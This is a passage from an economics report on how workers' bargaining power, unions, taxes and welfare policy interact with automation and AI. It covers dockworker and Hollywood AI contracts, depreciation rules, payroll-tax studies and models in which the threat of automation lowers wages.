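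These outsiders did not necessarily become unemployed. Haapanala and colleagues found that as robots spread, unemployment among less-educated workers stayed roughly constant in strongly unionised countries. In weakly unionised countries it fell from a much higher level to about the same rate. These national comparisons can't separate the effects of unions from those of the training systems and welfare states that often accompany them. Still, the studies together suggest that weaker unions would open more industrial jobs to young people and leave older workers with less protection when firms automate.

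### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, shows how a union can combine high pay with control over machines. In June 2024 it called off contract talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process lorries without union labour. About 45,000 members went on strike on 1 October. They returned after three days, when the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, which would take top basic pay from 39 dollars an hour to 63.

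The two sides postponed the automation question and extended the old contract until 15 January 2025. That contract already banned fully automated terminals and equipment, so the dispute was about semi-automated cranes, which stack containers largely by themselves while a person controls the remaining moves remotely. Employers wanted more of these cranes to fit more cargo onto crowded sites, but the union saw them as a step towards full automation. Talks broke down in November, but the two sides reached a deal on 8 January. Union members approved it in February with almost 99% of the vote, and it runs until September 2030.

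The new contract keeps the ban on full automation. It lets employers introduce semi-automated cranes but, according to press reports at the time, requires them to add a union worker for each one. The 62% pay rise would normally be a strong reason to automate. It raises basic pay for a job of 2,000 hours a year from 78,000 dollars before the strike to 126,000 dollars in the contract's last year. The staffing rule offsets much of this incentive. If a crane replaces one job and the employer must add another, s is one and the employer saves no wages, however high they are. The crane is then worth buying only if it saves land or moves containers faster.

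If a crane instead replaces two jobs and adds one, s is a half. For each hour of work the crane replaces, the employer saves half of the final hourly rate of 63 dollars, or 31.50 dollars. If the union then lost both the staffing rule and the whole pay rise, the employer would save the full old wage of 39 dollars. In this case weaker bargaining power increases automation, because employers have more reason to buy cranes than under the contract, even though labour is much cheaper.

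Around 1960, when shipping containers began to replace the loading of loose cargo by hand, the union won a royalty on container tonnage to compensate its members for lost work. A royalty gives workers a share of the gains from a machine but does not require the employer to keep any particular job, so it protects their incomes better than their jobs.

### What AI clauses forbid, permit and price

Agreements on AI use similar tools, although few of them ban the technology outright. The two Hollywood contracts below date from strikes in 2023 and ran until 2026:

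| Agreement | Forbids | Permits | Price to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Treating AI text as a writer's work, or making writers use AI | Writers' own use of AI, if the company agrees | No lower fee for a writer who reworks AI text |
| Hollywood actors, 2023 | Creating a digital copy of a performer without consent | Copies with consent, and wholly artificial performers after notice to the union | For a copy made for a production, pay for the days the performer would have worked |
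| Las Vegas hospitality workers, 2023 | No general ban | New technology, after notice | Severance of 2,000 dollars per year of service if technology eliminates the job |
| German works councils | Introducing AI that can monitor staff without the council's agreement | Uses that the agreement covers | Whatever the two sides negotiate |

The actors' clause is similar to a staffing rule with s = 1. A studio that copies an actor saves none of that actor's daily pay, so it has little reason to use the copy just to cut wages. But it can avoid this payment by using an artificial performer that doesn't resemble any real person, as long as it notifies the union and gives it a chance to bargain.

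The Las Vegas severance payment is a weaker deterrent. A worker with ten years' service would receive 20,000 dollars, which in the first example added only 2 dollars an hour to the cost of the machine. That could stop a hotel from buying a machine that would barely save money, but not one that costs a small fraction of the wage. Unlike lower wages, the payment does compensate the worker.

German works councils have more power because the law supports them. Any establishment with five or more employees can elect one. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026) explains that the council has a veto over matters subject to co-determination. These include AI systems that can monitor performance or behaviour. The veto doesn't directly cover job losses, but many workplace AI tools record what their users do, so a council can try to obtain training or job guarantees in return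 for its consent. *Workplace transformation* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, adds that in many countries, employers must also inform and consult employee representatives before AI-related restructuring.

The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of human resources, recommends involving works councils early because councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother work. It also advises employers to negotiate over categories of use instead of named products, so that an agreement still applies when the software changes. The employers' advice fits the German evidence on robots, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* describes the influence of employee representation on AI as largely unstudied. The institute's researchers are now combining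 company records with employer surveys to find out whether works councils change how much AI, and what kind, German firms adopt.

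## How taxes and welfare benefits change the price of labour against machines

Governments can influence the choice between workers and machines without changing anything about unions. Reforms meant to help business often combine lower unemployment benefits with tax cuts on equipment. Lower benefits weaken workers' outside option and reduce pay, which makes machines less attractive, while the tax cuts make machines cheaper. The combination could therefore increase or reduce automation.

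### Benefits, subsidies and payroll taxes

In the first example, where the worker's β is 0.5, cutting the outside option from 15 to 5 dollars lowers the wage from 25 to 20 dollars, just as halving β does. Either change stops the firm from buying the 22-dollar machine.

Governments can also make labour cheaper by paying part of its cost. A wage subsidy goes to the employer, while an in-work tax credit goes to the worker, who has to have a job to receive it. A payroll tax, which usually pays for social insurance, makes labour more expensive. Suppose that each of these is worth 10 dollars an hour:

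| Policy | Firm's labour cost | Worker's income | Firm's choice against a 22-dollar machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | Machine |
| Half the bargaining power (β = 0.25) | 20 | 20 | Worker |
| Benefit cut (b = 5) | 20 | 20 | Worker |
| Wage subsidy | 20 | 30 | Worker |
| In-work tax credit | 20 | 30 | Worker |
| Payroll tax | 30 | 20 | Machine |

The subsidy and the credit each add 10 dollars to the surplus, which the two sides divide equally. Which side receives the money doesn't matter, because the wage adjusts. Both policies discourage automation as much as the benefit cut does, but the worker gets 30 dollars instead of 20, at the taxpayer's expense. The payroll tax removes 10 dollars from the surplus, and each side bears half. If β were 0.25, the worker would bear only a quarter, because a worker with weak bargaining power has little surplus to lose.

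This changes when the wage can't adjust. If a national contract fixes it at 25 dollars, the employer keeps the whole subsidy and pays a net 15 dollars for labour. With a tax credit, labour still costs the employer 25 dollars because the worker keeps the whole credit, so the firm buys the machine. A minimum wage can have the same effect. In-work credits therefore discourage automation less reliably than wage subsidies, though they may also draw more people into low-paid work and hold down the pay of colleagues who don't qualify.

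The table probably exaggerates the effect of benefits, because most people who lose a job eventually find another. Suppose a worker who left would expect to spend a tenth of the time on benefits and the rest in a similar job. A 10-dollar benefit cut then lowers the outside option by only 1 dollar and the wage by 50 cents. If other employers cut pay too, jobs elsewhere become less attractive, and the wage falls by about 90 cents in total. That would be enough to keep the worker from being replaced by a machine that costs 24.50 dollars, but not by one that costs 22.

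The Hartz reforms don't isolate the effect of benefit cuts, because they changed hiring rules and subsidies at the same time.

### The tax cost of a machine

A firm deducts wages from its taxable profits in the year it pays them, but it normally has to spread the deduction for a machine over several years. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 1,000-dollar computer that a firm deducts over five years. At a tax rate of 35%, the deductions eventually save the firm 350 dollars in tax, but those savings are worth only 307 dollars on the day of purchase at a discount rate of 7%, because most of them come later.

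Let τ be the profit tax rate and z the present value of the deductions for each dollar spent, which is 0.88 for the computer. The deductions reduce the cost of a one-dollar machine to 1 − τz. The firm keeps only 1 − τ of each dollar that the machine earns, so to break even, the machine has to earn the usual return and wear multiplied by

(1 − τz)/(1 − τ)

This is the tax factor. It equals one if the firm can deduct the full price immediately, which accountants call full expensing. The profit tax then treats machines in the same way as wages. The factor rises above one when deductions come later:

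| Depreciation rule | z | Tax factor at a 35% rate | Tax factor at a 21% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | 0.89 | 1.059 | 1.029 |
| Half deducted immediately | 0.945 | 1.030 | 1.015 |
| Full expensing | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the current American rate of 21%, full expensing lowers the cost of using this equipment by about 2.8%. The saving was twice as large when the rate was 35%, because each deduction saved more tax. The saving also rises with interest rates. For the five-year computer, at a 21% tax rate, it is 3.2% if the firm discounts at 7% and 1.5% if it discounts at 3%.

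The threshold model shows how such a saving compares with a pay cut. Let the machine price be 10 under full expensing and 10.29 under the ordinary schedule. The share of tasks that the firm automates is then:

| Depreciation rule | Wage of 25 | Wage of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| Full expensing | 60.0% | 50.0% |

If a government introduced full expensing while pay fell from 25 to 20 dollars, automation would still drop from 58.8% to 50%. The tax change would offset only 1.5 points of the pay cut's effect. With the more realistic 90-cent fall in pay, the two effects would nearly cancel out.

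For most of this century, the United States has let firms deduct a fixed percentage of the price of equipment immediately, under a rule called bonus depreciation. Congress set the bonus at 30% in 2002 and later at 50%, and briefly raised it to 100% in 2010 and 2011. The 2017 tax law raised it to 100% until the end of 2022, after which it fell by 20 percentage points a year. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored the 100% bonus for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025.

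A firm that rents AI by the token deducts the bill immediately, just as it deducts wages. Depreciation rules affect its costs only through the prices that the computers' owners charge.

### Does the American tax system favour machines?

The tax factor leaves out taxes on workers, lenders and shareholders. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) includes them in effective tax rates on labour and equipment. The labour rate is the gap between what an hour of work costs the firm and what it is worth to the worker, as a percentage of the cost. The equipment rate is the corresponding gap between the return the firm has to earn and the return savers receive.

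Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) put the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5%, mostly from payroll and income taxes, or 33.5% if it includes the benefits people lose when they take a job. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. Faster tax depreciation accounted for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s. Under full expensing, a firm that borrows can face a negative rate because it deducts both the interest and the whole price of the machine.

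Unequal tax rates on labour and machines can make automation excessive, much as worker rents do. A firm that replaces a 25-dollar worker with a 24-dollar machine saves 1 dollar. If the worker doesn't find another job, the government loses more than 6 dollars in tax. Firms ignore that loss, so they automate some tasks where the gain to the economy is tiny or negative.

Acemoglu and colleagues then calculated the taxes that would be best in their model while raising the same revenue. These were 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital, almost the reverse of the actual pattern. They also considered a special tax on automation, which would apply only to machines in tasks where people still have an advantage. With this tax, a firm would automate such a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. They compared both policies with the tax system of the 2010s, and the last row shows what the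 model implies for the tax cuts that Congress actually made:

| Change | Range of automated tasks | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on labour and capital | −4.1% | +4.0% | +0.8 points |
| Automation tax of 10.15% | −3.3% | +1.1% | +1.9 points |
| Actual cuts in equipment taxes, 2000 to 2018 | about +2.5% | +1.5% | −0.4 points |

The automation tax raises the labour share most because it moves tasks back to people without making machines more expensive in the tasks that stay automated. A general tax on capital also moves tasks back to people, but it makes machines more expensive in the tasks that stay automated. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between tasks, that higher price increases machines' share of costs.

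The last row is the most relevant to the fall in the labour share. Even in a model built to show that taxes encourage automation, nearly two decades of tax cuts on equipment lowered the labour share by less than half a percentage point. The official American share fell by several points over the same period, so taxes can't be a main cause unless the model greatly understates their effect.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick objects mainly to its assumption about how savers respond to taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the after-tax return increases the supply of capital by 0.65%, about the same as the response they assume for labour. Zwick cites estimates of 6% to 14% from an earlier round of bonus depreciation. If capital responds that strongly, taxing it greatly reduces investment, and the best tax on it would be much lower. Acemoglu and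 colleagues reply that those estimates don't measure the long-run response of savers, and that the American system would still be biased against labour even if the response were 1%.

The case for taxing labour less also depends on a 15% gap between the market wage and what workers would accept. Acemoglu and colleagues derive this gap from the pay that people lose after a layoff, so it partly measures worker rents. Zwick notes that capital markets have imperfections too, and when Acemoglu and colleagues added an equal gap for capital, the gains from reform fell by about half. Katz adds that American workers have lost much of their bargaining power in recent decades, which should have narrowed the gap for labour. He thinks this could have offset the effect of lower equipment taxes on excessive automation.

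Both commentators doubt that a government could run an automation tax, since officials would have to work out which tasks each machine takes over. Firms already pay consultants to relabel parts of buildings as equipment that qualifies for bonus depreciation, and Zwick predicts that an automation tax would also create plenty of work for accountants. Katz also warns that a country might lose jobs by discouraging automation in industries that compete with foreign firms. He cites French research in which automation increased employment in those industries but not in others.

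Think tanks that favour lower taxes on investment object to the whole approach. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that the analysis ignores the useful work that a cashier can do after a self-checkout machine takes over. ITIF (2020), which promotes technological innovation, criticises a related policy brief, arguing that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation's objection is only partly fair, because the model lets workers move to other tasks. But the model's gains from reform come largely from higher employment, so they would be smaller if displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well.

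### When the government makes equipment cheaper

If equipment mainly replaces workers, bonus depreciation should have reduced employment in the factories that benefited most from it. Curtis and colleagues tested this with confidential census data on American manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. The benefit varied because the tax authority assigns similar equipment to different schedules depending on the industry that uses it. A plant that would otherwise have to wait longer for its deductions gains more from a bonus. They compared the third of plants that gained most with the rest, and found these differences by 2011:

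| Outcome | Difference at the plants that gained most |
|---|---|
| Capital stock | +7.8% |
| Employment | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings | −2.7% |

Earnings fell because the plants hired more people from groups that tend to earn less: young people, less educated people, women, and Black and Hispanic workers. Productivity did not change measurably. Curtis and colleagues attribute about 90% of the growth in production jobs to scale, meaning that lower costs let the plants produce and sell more. They conclude that the plants didn't, on average, replace workers with machines, since employment grew at least as fast as capital.

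This is strong evidence that cheaper equipment doesn't always reduce employment, but weaker evidence about automation. Bonus depreciation covers drills as well as drilling robots, and robots made up less than 0.3% of the world's equipment investment in this period, according to a study that Curtis and colleagues cite. Jobs did grow more in industries more likely to adopt robots. But the comparison measures only the difference between plants, and some of the new workers may have come from plants that benefited less.

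Other studies of the same policy found weaker benefits for workers. In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019) found that counties with more of the favoured industries gained jobs, at a cost of about 53,000 dollars in tax revenue per job, but average earnings did not rise. Employment rose and then levelled off, while capital kept growing. Garrett and colleagues infer that firms substitute capital for labour more easily over time, with an elasticity that can exceed one. Zwick also cites work by Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang, who found that firms that bought more equipment because of tax incentives employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

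Garrett and colleagues estimate a cost per job of about a third of the 163,000 dollars that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for the equipment tax cuts up to the 2010s. The two figures cover somewhat different tax changes, but the gap suggests that the task model may understate how much firms expand when equipment becomes cheaper.

Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) point out in *Integrators* that recent studies from several countries agree with Curtis and colleagues that firms hire more people when they invest but keep the same mix of skills. They suggest that firms often don't hire workers with the skills that new machinery needs most. If a factory buys those skills from a specialist company, data on the factory alone would miss some of the gains for skilled workers.

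Bargaining power also affected how firms used the tax break. Equitable Growth's *Recent working paper explores connection between capital investment and labor demand* reports that investment rose more in less unionised plants and in right-to-work states. Curtis and colleagues interpret this as evidence that machines and production workers are complements, because plants with cheaper labour had more reason to expand. Hold-up would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, weaker unions and cheaper equipment together increased investment, mostly in equipment that people operate.

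### When payroll taxes change

Payroll taxes offer a fairly clean test of how labour costs affect automation because, unlike a strong union, they raise these costs without giving workers a claim on the returns from investment or a say in decisions about machines. The test works only if firms bear some of the tax. The traditional view in economics is that workers bear nearly all of it through lower pay, which would leave firms little reason to automate.

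In Finland, firms bore the cost of a higher payroll tax. Benzarti and Harju (2021), in *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production*, studied a rule under which a firm paid a higher payroll tax rate once its annual depreciation exceeded 50,500 euros. They compared firms on either side of this threshold, excluding those so close to it that they might have adjusted their accounts to stay below. The tax rate was 2.6 percentage points higher above the threshold, but workers' earnings were about the same.

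Firms above the threshold employed 8.9% fewer people. The losses were among manual and routine workers, whose numbers were 20.7% lower, and people who had not finished high school. The number of college graduates did not clearly change. Most of these differences disappeared after 2010, when Finland abolished the threshold, so the tax probably caused them.

The firms' investment in machinery was 18% lower, when it should have risen if they had simply replaced routine workers with machines. Benzarti and Harju think the tax left firms short of cash, so they cut back on both workers and machines. The ratio of labour to capital still fell, which suggests that there was also some substitution towards machines. The rule may also have reduced investment directly, because a firm just above the threshold could escape the higher tax by buying less equipment and so reducing its depreciation.

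Firms' cash also seems to have mattered when Sweden cut payroll taxes for young workers. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* found that firms with many young employees expanded their workforce, capital, sales and profits, with apparently stronger effects where credit was scarce. These firms also raised pay for older employees, whose payroll tax had not changed, so workers shared in the firm's gain, as the bargaining formula predicts. In this case, cheaper labour led firms to buy more capital. In a study of regional tax cuts in Finland, Benzarti and Harju likewise found that lower payroll taxes helped firms get through a recession.

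The most direct evidence on automation comes from Norway, where employers paid lower payroll taxes for staff who lived in remote areas until a European ruling forced the government to start raising those rates in 2004. *Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) compares medium-sized and large firms that expected a big increase with similar firms that expected almost none. The expected tax rates of the two groups differed by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Pay changed in the same way in both groups, so the tax made labour more expensive for the affected firms.

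Employment at these firms fell by about 6%, almost entirely because they hired fewer people and opened fewer new plants. Existing employees were no more likely to lose their jobs. The share of firms that imported automation equipment rose by about 2 percentage points, from 23%, though this estimate is imprecise. Investment per worker increased by nearly 14%. Fewer firms did research, but those that did spent about 23% more on it. Only the larger firms automated more and developed more labour-saving methods, presumably because they could spread the fixed cost over more output.

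Output per worker rose by 6.2%, but total factor productivity rose by only 0.4%. The firms therefore replaced labour without becoming much more efficient, which is roughly what Acemoglu and colleagues would expect when taxes encourage automation.

The labour share of the affected firms fell by about 5%, equivalent to a fall from 60% to 57%. In the task model, more expensive labour lowers the labour share only if σ + ρ exceeds one. At a labour share of 60%, this fall implies a sum of about 3, far above the 0.6 in Jacobo's survey of earlier estimates. A sum that high implies that firms reassigned many tasks to machines. If the same response applied in reverse, a general loss of bargaining power would raise the labour share because firms would move tasks from machines back to workers.

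In July 2006 the European authority unexpectedly reversed its decision, and in 2007 Norway's tax rates returned to their old levels. Labour became as cheap as before, but by 2010 neither employment nor the labour share at the affected firms had recovered relative to the other firms. Ku and colleagues think the firms had probably switched to methods that used more capital and kept them. Some firms may also have hesitated to hire in case the tax rose again. Many machines last longer than four years, so the losses may not have been permanent.

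## How automation and AI weaken workers' bargaining power in turn

The Norwegian firms that had moved towards machines needed fewer workers, and workers have less bargaining power when their employer can do without them. This can happen even before a firm buys a machine, because an employer who could automate a job loses less if wage talks fail.

### The firm's alternative to agreement

The bargaining formula assumed that the firm earns nothing if it and the worker part. Suppose instead that a machine could do the job for M dollars an hour. The firm would then earn y − M without the worker, so the surplus from employing someone shrinks from y − b to M − b. As long as M lies between b and y, the wage is

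w = b + β(M − b)

For the worker who produces 35 dollars an hour, has an outside option of 15 and a β of 0.5, this gives:

| Hourly cost of the machine | Firm's profit if talks fail | Surplus | Wage | Labour share of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0 | 20 | 25.00 | 71% |
| 30 | 5 | 15 | 22.50 | 64% |
| 22 | 13 | 7 | 18.50 | 53% |
| 16 | 19 | 1 | 15.50 | 44% |

The firm employs the worker in every row, yet the labour share falls by up to 27 percentage points. In most earlier examples, the wage was already fixed when the firm compared it with the machine, but here it adjusts to the machine.

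β stays at 0.5 throughout, because the worker still gets half of whatever surplus there is. But a researcher who didn't know about the 22-dollar machine would see the worker getting 3.50 of an apparent surplus of 20, and would conclude that β had fallen to 0.175. Some of what looks like a loss of bargaining power in wage data may therefore be an effect of technology.

The formula may exaggerate the effect of expensive machines. At a wage of 25 dollars, the firm earns 10 dollars an hour from the job, so it would not switch to the 30-dollar machine, which would earn it only 5. If workers ignore threats that the firm wouldn't carry out, the 30-dollar machine has no effect on pay, and the 22-dollar machine lowers the wage only to 22 dollars.

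### Leduc and Liu's model

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built this threat into a model in which firms and workers take time to find each other. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled vacancy learns what it would cost to automate the position. Call this cost x, the value of having a robot in the position A, and the value of keeping the vacancy open V. The firm automates if

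x < A − V

Otherwise, it advertises the job. If it finds a worker, the two bargain over the wage. If it doesn't, it keeps the vacancy and can consider automation again next quarter.

The option to automate is valuable even if firms rarely use it. Suppose that A exceeds V by 10 and that x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The firm then automates in 10% of quarters and gains 5 on average each time, so the option adds about 0.5 per quarter to the value of an unfilled vacancy.

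That value enters the wage bargain. If E is the value to the firm of having a worker in the job, the firm gains E − V from an agreement, and the two sides divide the total surplus S so that

firm's gain = E − V = (1 − β)S, and worker's gain = βS

When V, the value of an unfilled vacancy, is higher, a firm gains less from hiring and agrees only to a lower wage. In a boom, automation becomes more profitable and V rises, which holds back pay just when a shortage of workers would normally raise it. A higher V also encourages firms to create vacancies, and workers fill some of them. The threat of automation can therefore lower wages and raise employment at the same time.

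The estimated effect has shrunk as the model has developed. *Robots or Workers?*, an early draft by Leduc and Liu (2020), fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 2018. The number of vacancies per job seeker fluctuated about 40 times as much as wages, but only about 9 times as much when automation stayed constant. Automation thus accounted for more than three quarters of the ratio. A summary of the February 2023 version, *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, puts automation's contribution at 36%. One difference is that the draft treated robots and workers as perfect substitutes, while the later version does not.

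The predicted effect on wages also changed. In the draft, an improvement in automation technology lowered pay. In a variant of the later model, described in the *Online Appendix* (Leduc and Liu, 2023), pay rises less than half as much as productivity, so the labour share falls. Unemployment also falls. But when the model includes skilled people who work with the robots, the same improvement raises unemployment and slightly raises the labour share, presumably because skilled workers receive much of the income from automated production.

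An early version of Leduc and Liu's model implied a large effect on the labour share. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's Economic Letter *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019) estimated that the American share would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018, instead of 56%, if automation had stayed at its average level. That estimate combines the effects of actual automation and the threat of it, and it predates the revisions that reduced the threat's importance. Leduc and Liu also note in their 2020 draft that the model describes how the labour share moves over the business cycle, not its long-run trend.

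The threat of automation has different effects from a lower β. In the 2020 draft, Leduc and Liu switched off changes in automation and halved β to 0.25. Employment then fluctuated less than in the model with the threat. When firms and households came to value future income more, wages and the labour share rose, whereas they fell in the model with the threat.

### Do workers accept less under threat?

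*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combined an American household survey with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. Workers in more automatable occupations earned less, even where firms had not adopted the technology, and experience raised their pay by less. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. This is consistent with the formula, because workers with a high β have more to lose. The 22-dollar machine lowers the wage by 6.50 dollars when β is 0.5 and by 3.25 dollars when it is 0.25. However, automatable occupations also differ from others in ways that could lower pay.

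In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) found, by contrast, that more exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weak. The paper measured employers' power by the gap between what one more worker adds to a manufacturer's revenue and what the worker earns. At the average German plant, workers received 79 cents of each euro of revenue that an additional worker brought in. Byambasuren compared districts between 1998 and 2018, using robot adoption in six other European countries to isolate changes that didn't originate in Germany.

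Both results could be right, since workers in a strong union have more pay to lose but may also be able to stop the firm from carrying out its threat. The German result is narrow, though, because robot exposure had no statistically significant effect on the wages or employment of routine workers nationwide.

The threat of automation can even raise pay. Byambasuren cites research on American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, in the years just before motor trucks replaced them. Young people avoided the occupation, and those who still entered it earned more to compensate for its poor prospects.

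### Robots and union membership

Automation can also weaken the organisations that bargain for workers. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) studied 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Most of these countries publish no regional figures on union membership, so the researchers estimated them. They used surveys to estimate how likely different types of people were to belong to a union, then combined those estimates with census data on how many people of each type lived in each region. The results closely matched official figures in Norway and Finland.

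They counted a region as more exposed to robots if it had originally specialised in industries that later installed many of them. To isolate the effect of technology, they used the falling price of computers and the rising power of computer chips to predict where robots would spread. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, about 17 robots per 100,000 workers, lowered union density by 0.344 standard deviations.

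The effect is about 0.18 percentage points, or roughly half the average annual decline. It looks large in standard deviations because the standard deviation covers only the small differences that remain after removing national trends and each region's usual level. Successive waves of robots could have a larger combined effect.

Union density fell mainly because jobs moved between industries. Robots spread most in industries that already had many union members. These industries' share of employment then shrank, while work grew in areas such as logistics, where unions find it harder to organise. Within industries, Agnolin and colleagues found no clear effect on density, though their estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule one out. European manufacturers tend to reduce employment by hiring less, and existing employees are more likely than new ones to be union members, so density can stay stable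 as a factory's workforce shrinks.

*Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) compared US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014, using robot adoption in Europe to predict adoption in American industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the unionised share of workers by 0.07 percentage points, or about 700 members. The national share has fallen by an average of 0.24 points a year since 1983, so this is less than a third of one year's decline. Robots had no effect on strikes or on public-sector unions, whose members do work that robots can't easily take over.

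Balcázar explains the decline differently from Agnolin and colleagues. He argues that robots make skilled workers more productive, so these workers lose more by striking and gain less from a union that narrows pay differences. He attributes unions' loss of political influence more to falling membership than to lost jobs. Members of Congress from districts exposed to robots were less likely to vote as unions wanted, which could eventually weaken minimum wages and other labour institutions too.

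Neither study implies that automation weakens every union. *Machines Against Workers?*, by Becher and Stegmueller, argues that robots affect some unions differently from others and that averages hide this. Fear of automation may also encourage workers to organise. Byambasuren cites a study by Golin and Rauh in which Americans who feared losing their jobs to automation were more likely to say they would join a union.

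### When weaker workers slow automation

If the threat of automation lowers wages, it also reduces the gain from automating. With the 22-dollar machine, the threat cuts the wage from 25 dollars to 18.50, so the firm has no reason to buy the machine. As with efficient bargaining, this protects the job only if the wage can fall and the machine costs more than the worker's outside option.

Falling machine prices can therefore overwhelm the effect. In the threshold model, halving the machine price from 10 to 5 dollars raised automation from 60% of tasks to 80% at a wage of 25 dollars. Suppose pay falls by 1% for every two percentage points of extra automation. The wage then settles at about 22.75 dollars and automation at about 78%. Workers' weaker bargaining power slightly limits the spread of machines but can't reverse it, because in this example pay stays below 25 dollars only if automation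 stays above 60%.

Lower wages make automation less attractive, but a weaker union can reverse this effect. If earlier automation has left a union too small to keep its staffing rules, a machine that those rules made unprofitable can become worth buying even though wages have fallen. The effect of lower wages probably comes first, because the threat of automation can affect the next wage round, whereas a union may take years to lose its members and then its contract terms.

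Lower wages may also leave automation above the level that is best for firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) analyse firms whose customers include one another's workers. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but other firms lose most of the sales when those workers spend less. In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, and each dollar of wages it replaces reduces spending on the industry's products by 35 cents. With many competitors, firms then automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

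If the wage in this illustration fell from 25 dollars to 20 while AI still cost 7.50, firms would automate 29% less. Excess automation would shrink by only 20%, because lower-paid workers still cut their spending when they lose their jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show more generally that falling wages can delay excess automation but can't eliminate it once it has begun. Their result has not been tested on data, and it depends on workers not quickly finding equally good jobs.

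### Early signs from AI

There is more evidence on how AI affects jobs than on how it affects bargaining. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work in which Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors find early signs that AI disproportionately affects entry-level workers. That would fit Leduc and Liu's assumption that firms automate vacancies, not jobs that people already hold. But fewer openings for beginners doesn't mean that those who are hired accept lower pay, or that unions settle for less.

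Companies themselves have cited AI as a reason for layoffs. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also report that over 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI cited as a main reason in more than half of the cases. These figures record the reasons given for layoffs and don't measure AI's effect. A company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales or earlier overhiring. Even when AI isn't the cause, such statements could make workers more cautious about asking for a raise.

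Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* reports a study in which unionised workers were better protected than others against potential threats from AI. Contract clauses on AI could be one reason, but unionised jobs may also differ from other jobs in how much of the work AI can do.

AI may affect pay most in jobs that it can't yet do well. When AI still needs a lot of checking, the total cost of using it may be close to the worker's wage, so the worker could keep the job by accepting less. But if an AI agent reliably completes a task for a tenth of what a person charges, its cost is probably below the worker's outside option, and a pay cut wouldn't prevent the task from being automated.

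### Why simple correlations mislead

Strong unions can encourage firms to buy robots, which can then shrink unions. The first effect makes robots more common where unions are strong, while the second makes them more common where unions have declined. If the two effects were equally strong, the data would show no correlation between unions and robots even though each affected the other.

In the European study by Agnolin and colleagues, one unit of robot exposure was associated with 0.18 points lower union density in a simple comparison that allowed only for regional differences and national trends. The estimate rose to 0.43 points when they used advances in computing to isolate the effect of robots. They suggest that strong unions may have given firms a reason to automate, which would make the simple comparison understate how much robots reduced membership. Manufacturing industries with more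 union members in 2002 did install more robots afterwards, although robots may simply have suited their work better.

The correction is imperfect because cheaper, faster chips also improved office software and made it easier to coordinate production abroad. If those changes eliminated union jobs in the same regions, the 0.43 figure includes some of their effect.

The same problem affects studies of whether unions encourage automation. If robots had already weakened employee representation in some of the European workplaces Belloc and colleagues surveyed, their results would understate how much representation encourages the use of robots. Presidente partly avoided this problem by using the strength of labour institutions at the start of the period.

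Over time, the bias can run the other way. Automation caused some of the decline in unions, so the fact that unions shrank while robots spread could be mistaken for evidence that weaker unions lead to more automation. But robots can't explain most of the decline, because their numbers grew rapidly only from the mid-1990s, about four decades after American unions began to shrink.

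## How much weaker bargaining power explains of the labour share, wages and employment

While American workers were losing bargaining power, automation also spread, equipment became cheaper and some firms gained more control over their markets. Any of these changes could have lowered the labour share. Economists try to tell them apart by looking at profits, jobs, investment and prices as well:

| Explanation | Labour share | Profits | Unemployment | Investment relative to output | Prices |
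|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker bargaining power | Falls | Rise | Falls | Falls | Less pressure from wages |
| More automation | Falls | Uncertain | Rises | Rises | Fall if machines cut costs |
| More market power for firms | Falls | Rise | Rises | Falls | Rise |
| Cheaper capital | Falls only if σ is above one | Rise | Probably falls | Rises, at least in quantity | Fall, especially for equipment |

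These are the usual predictions, but some depend on the model. For instance, weaker bargaining power may lower the labour share only temporarily.

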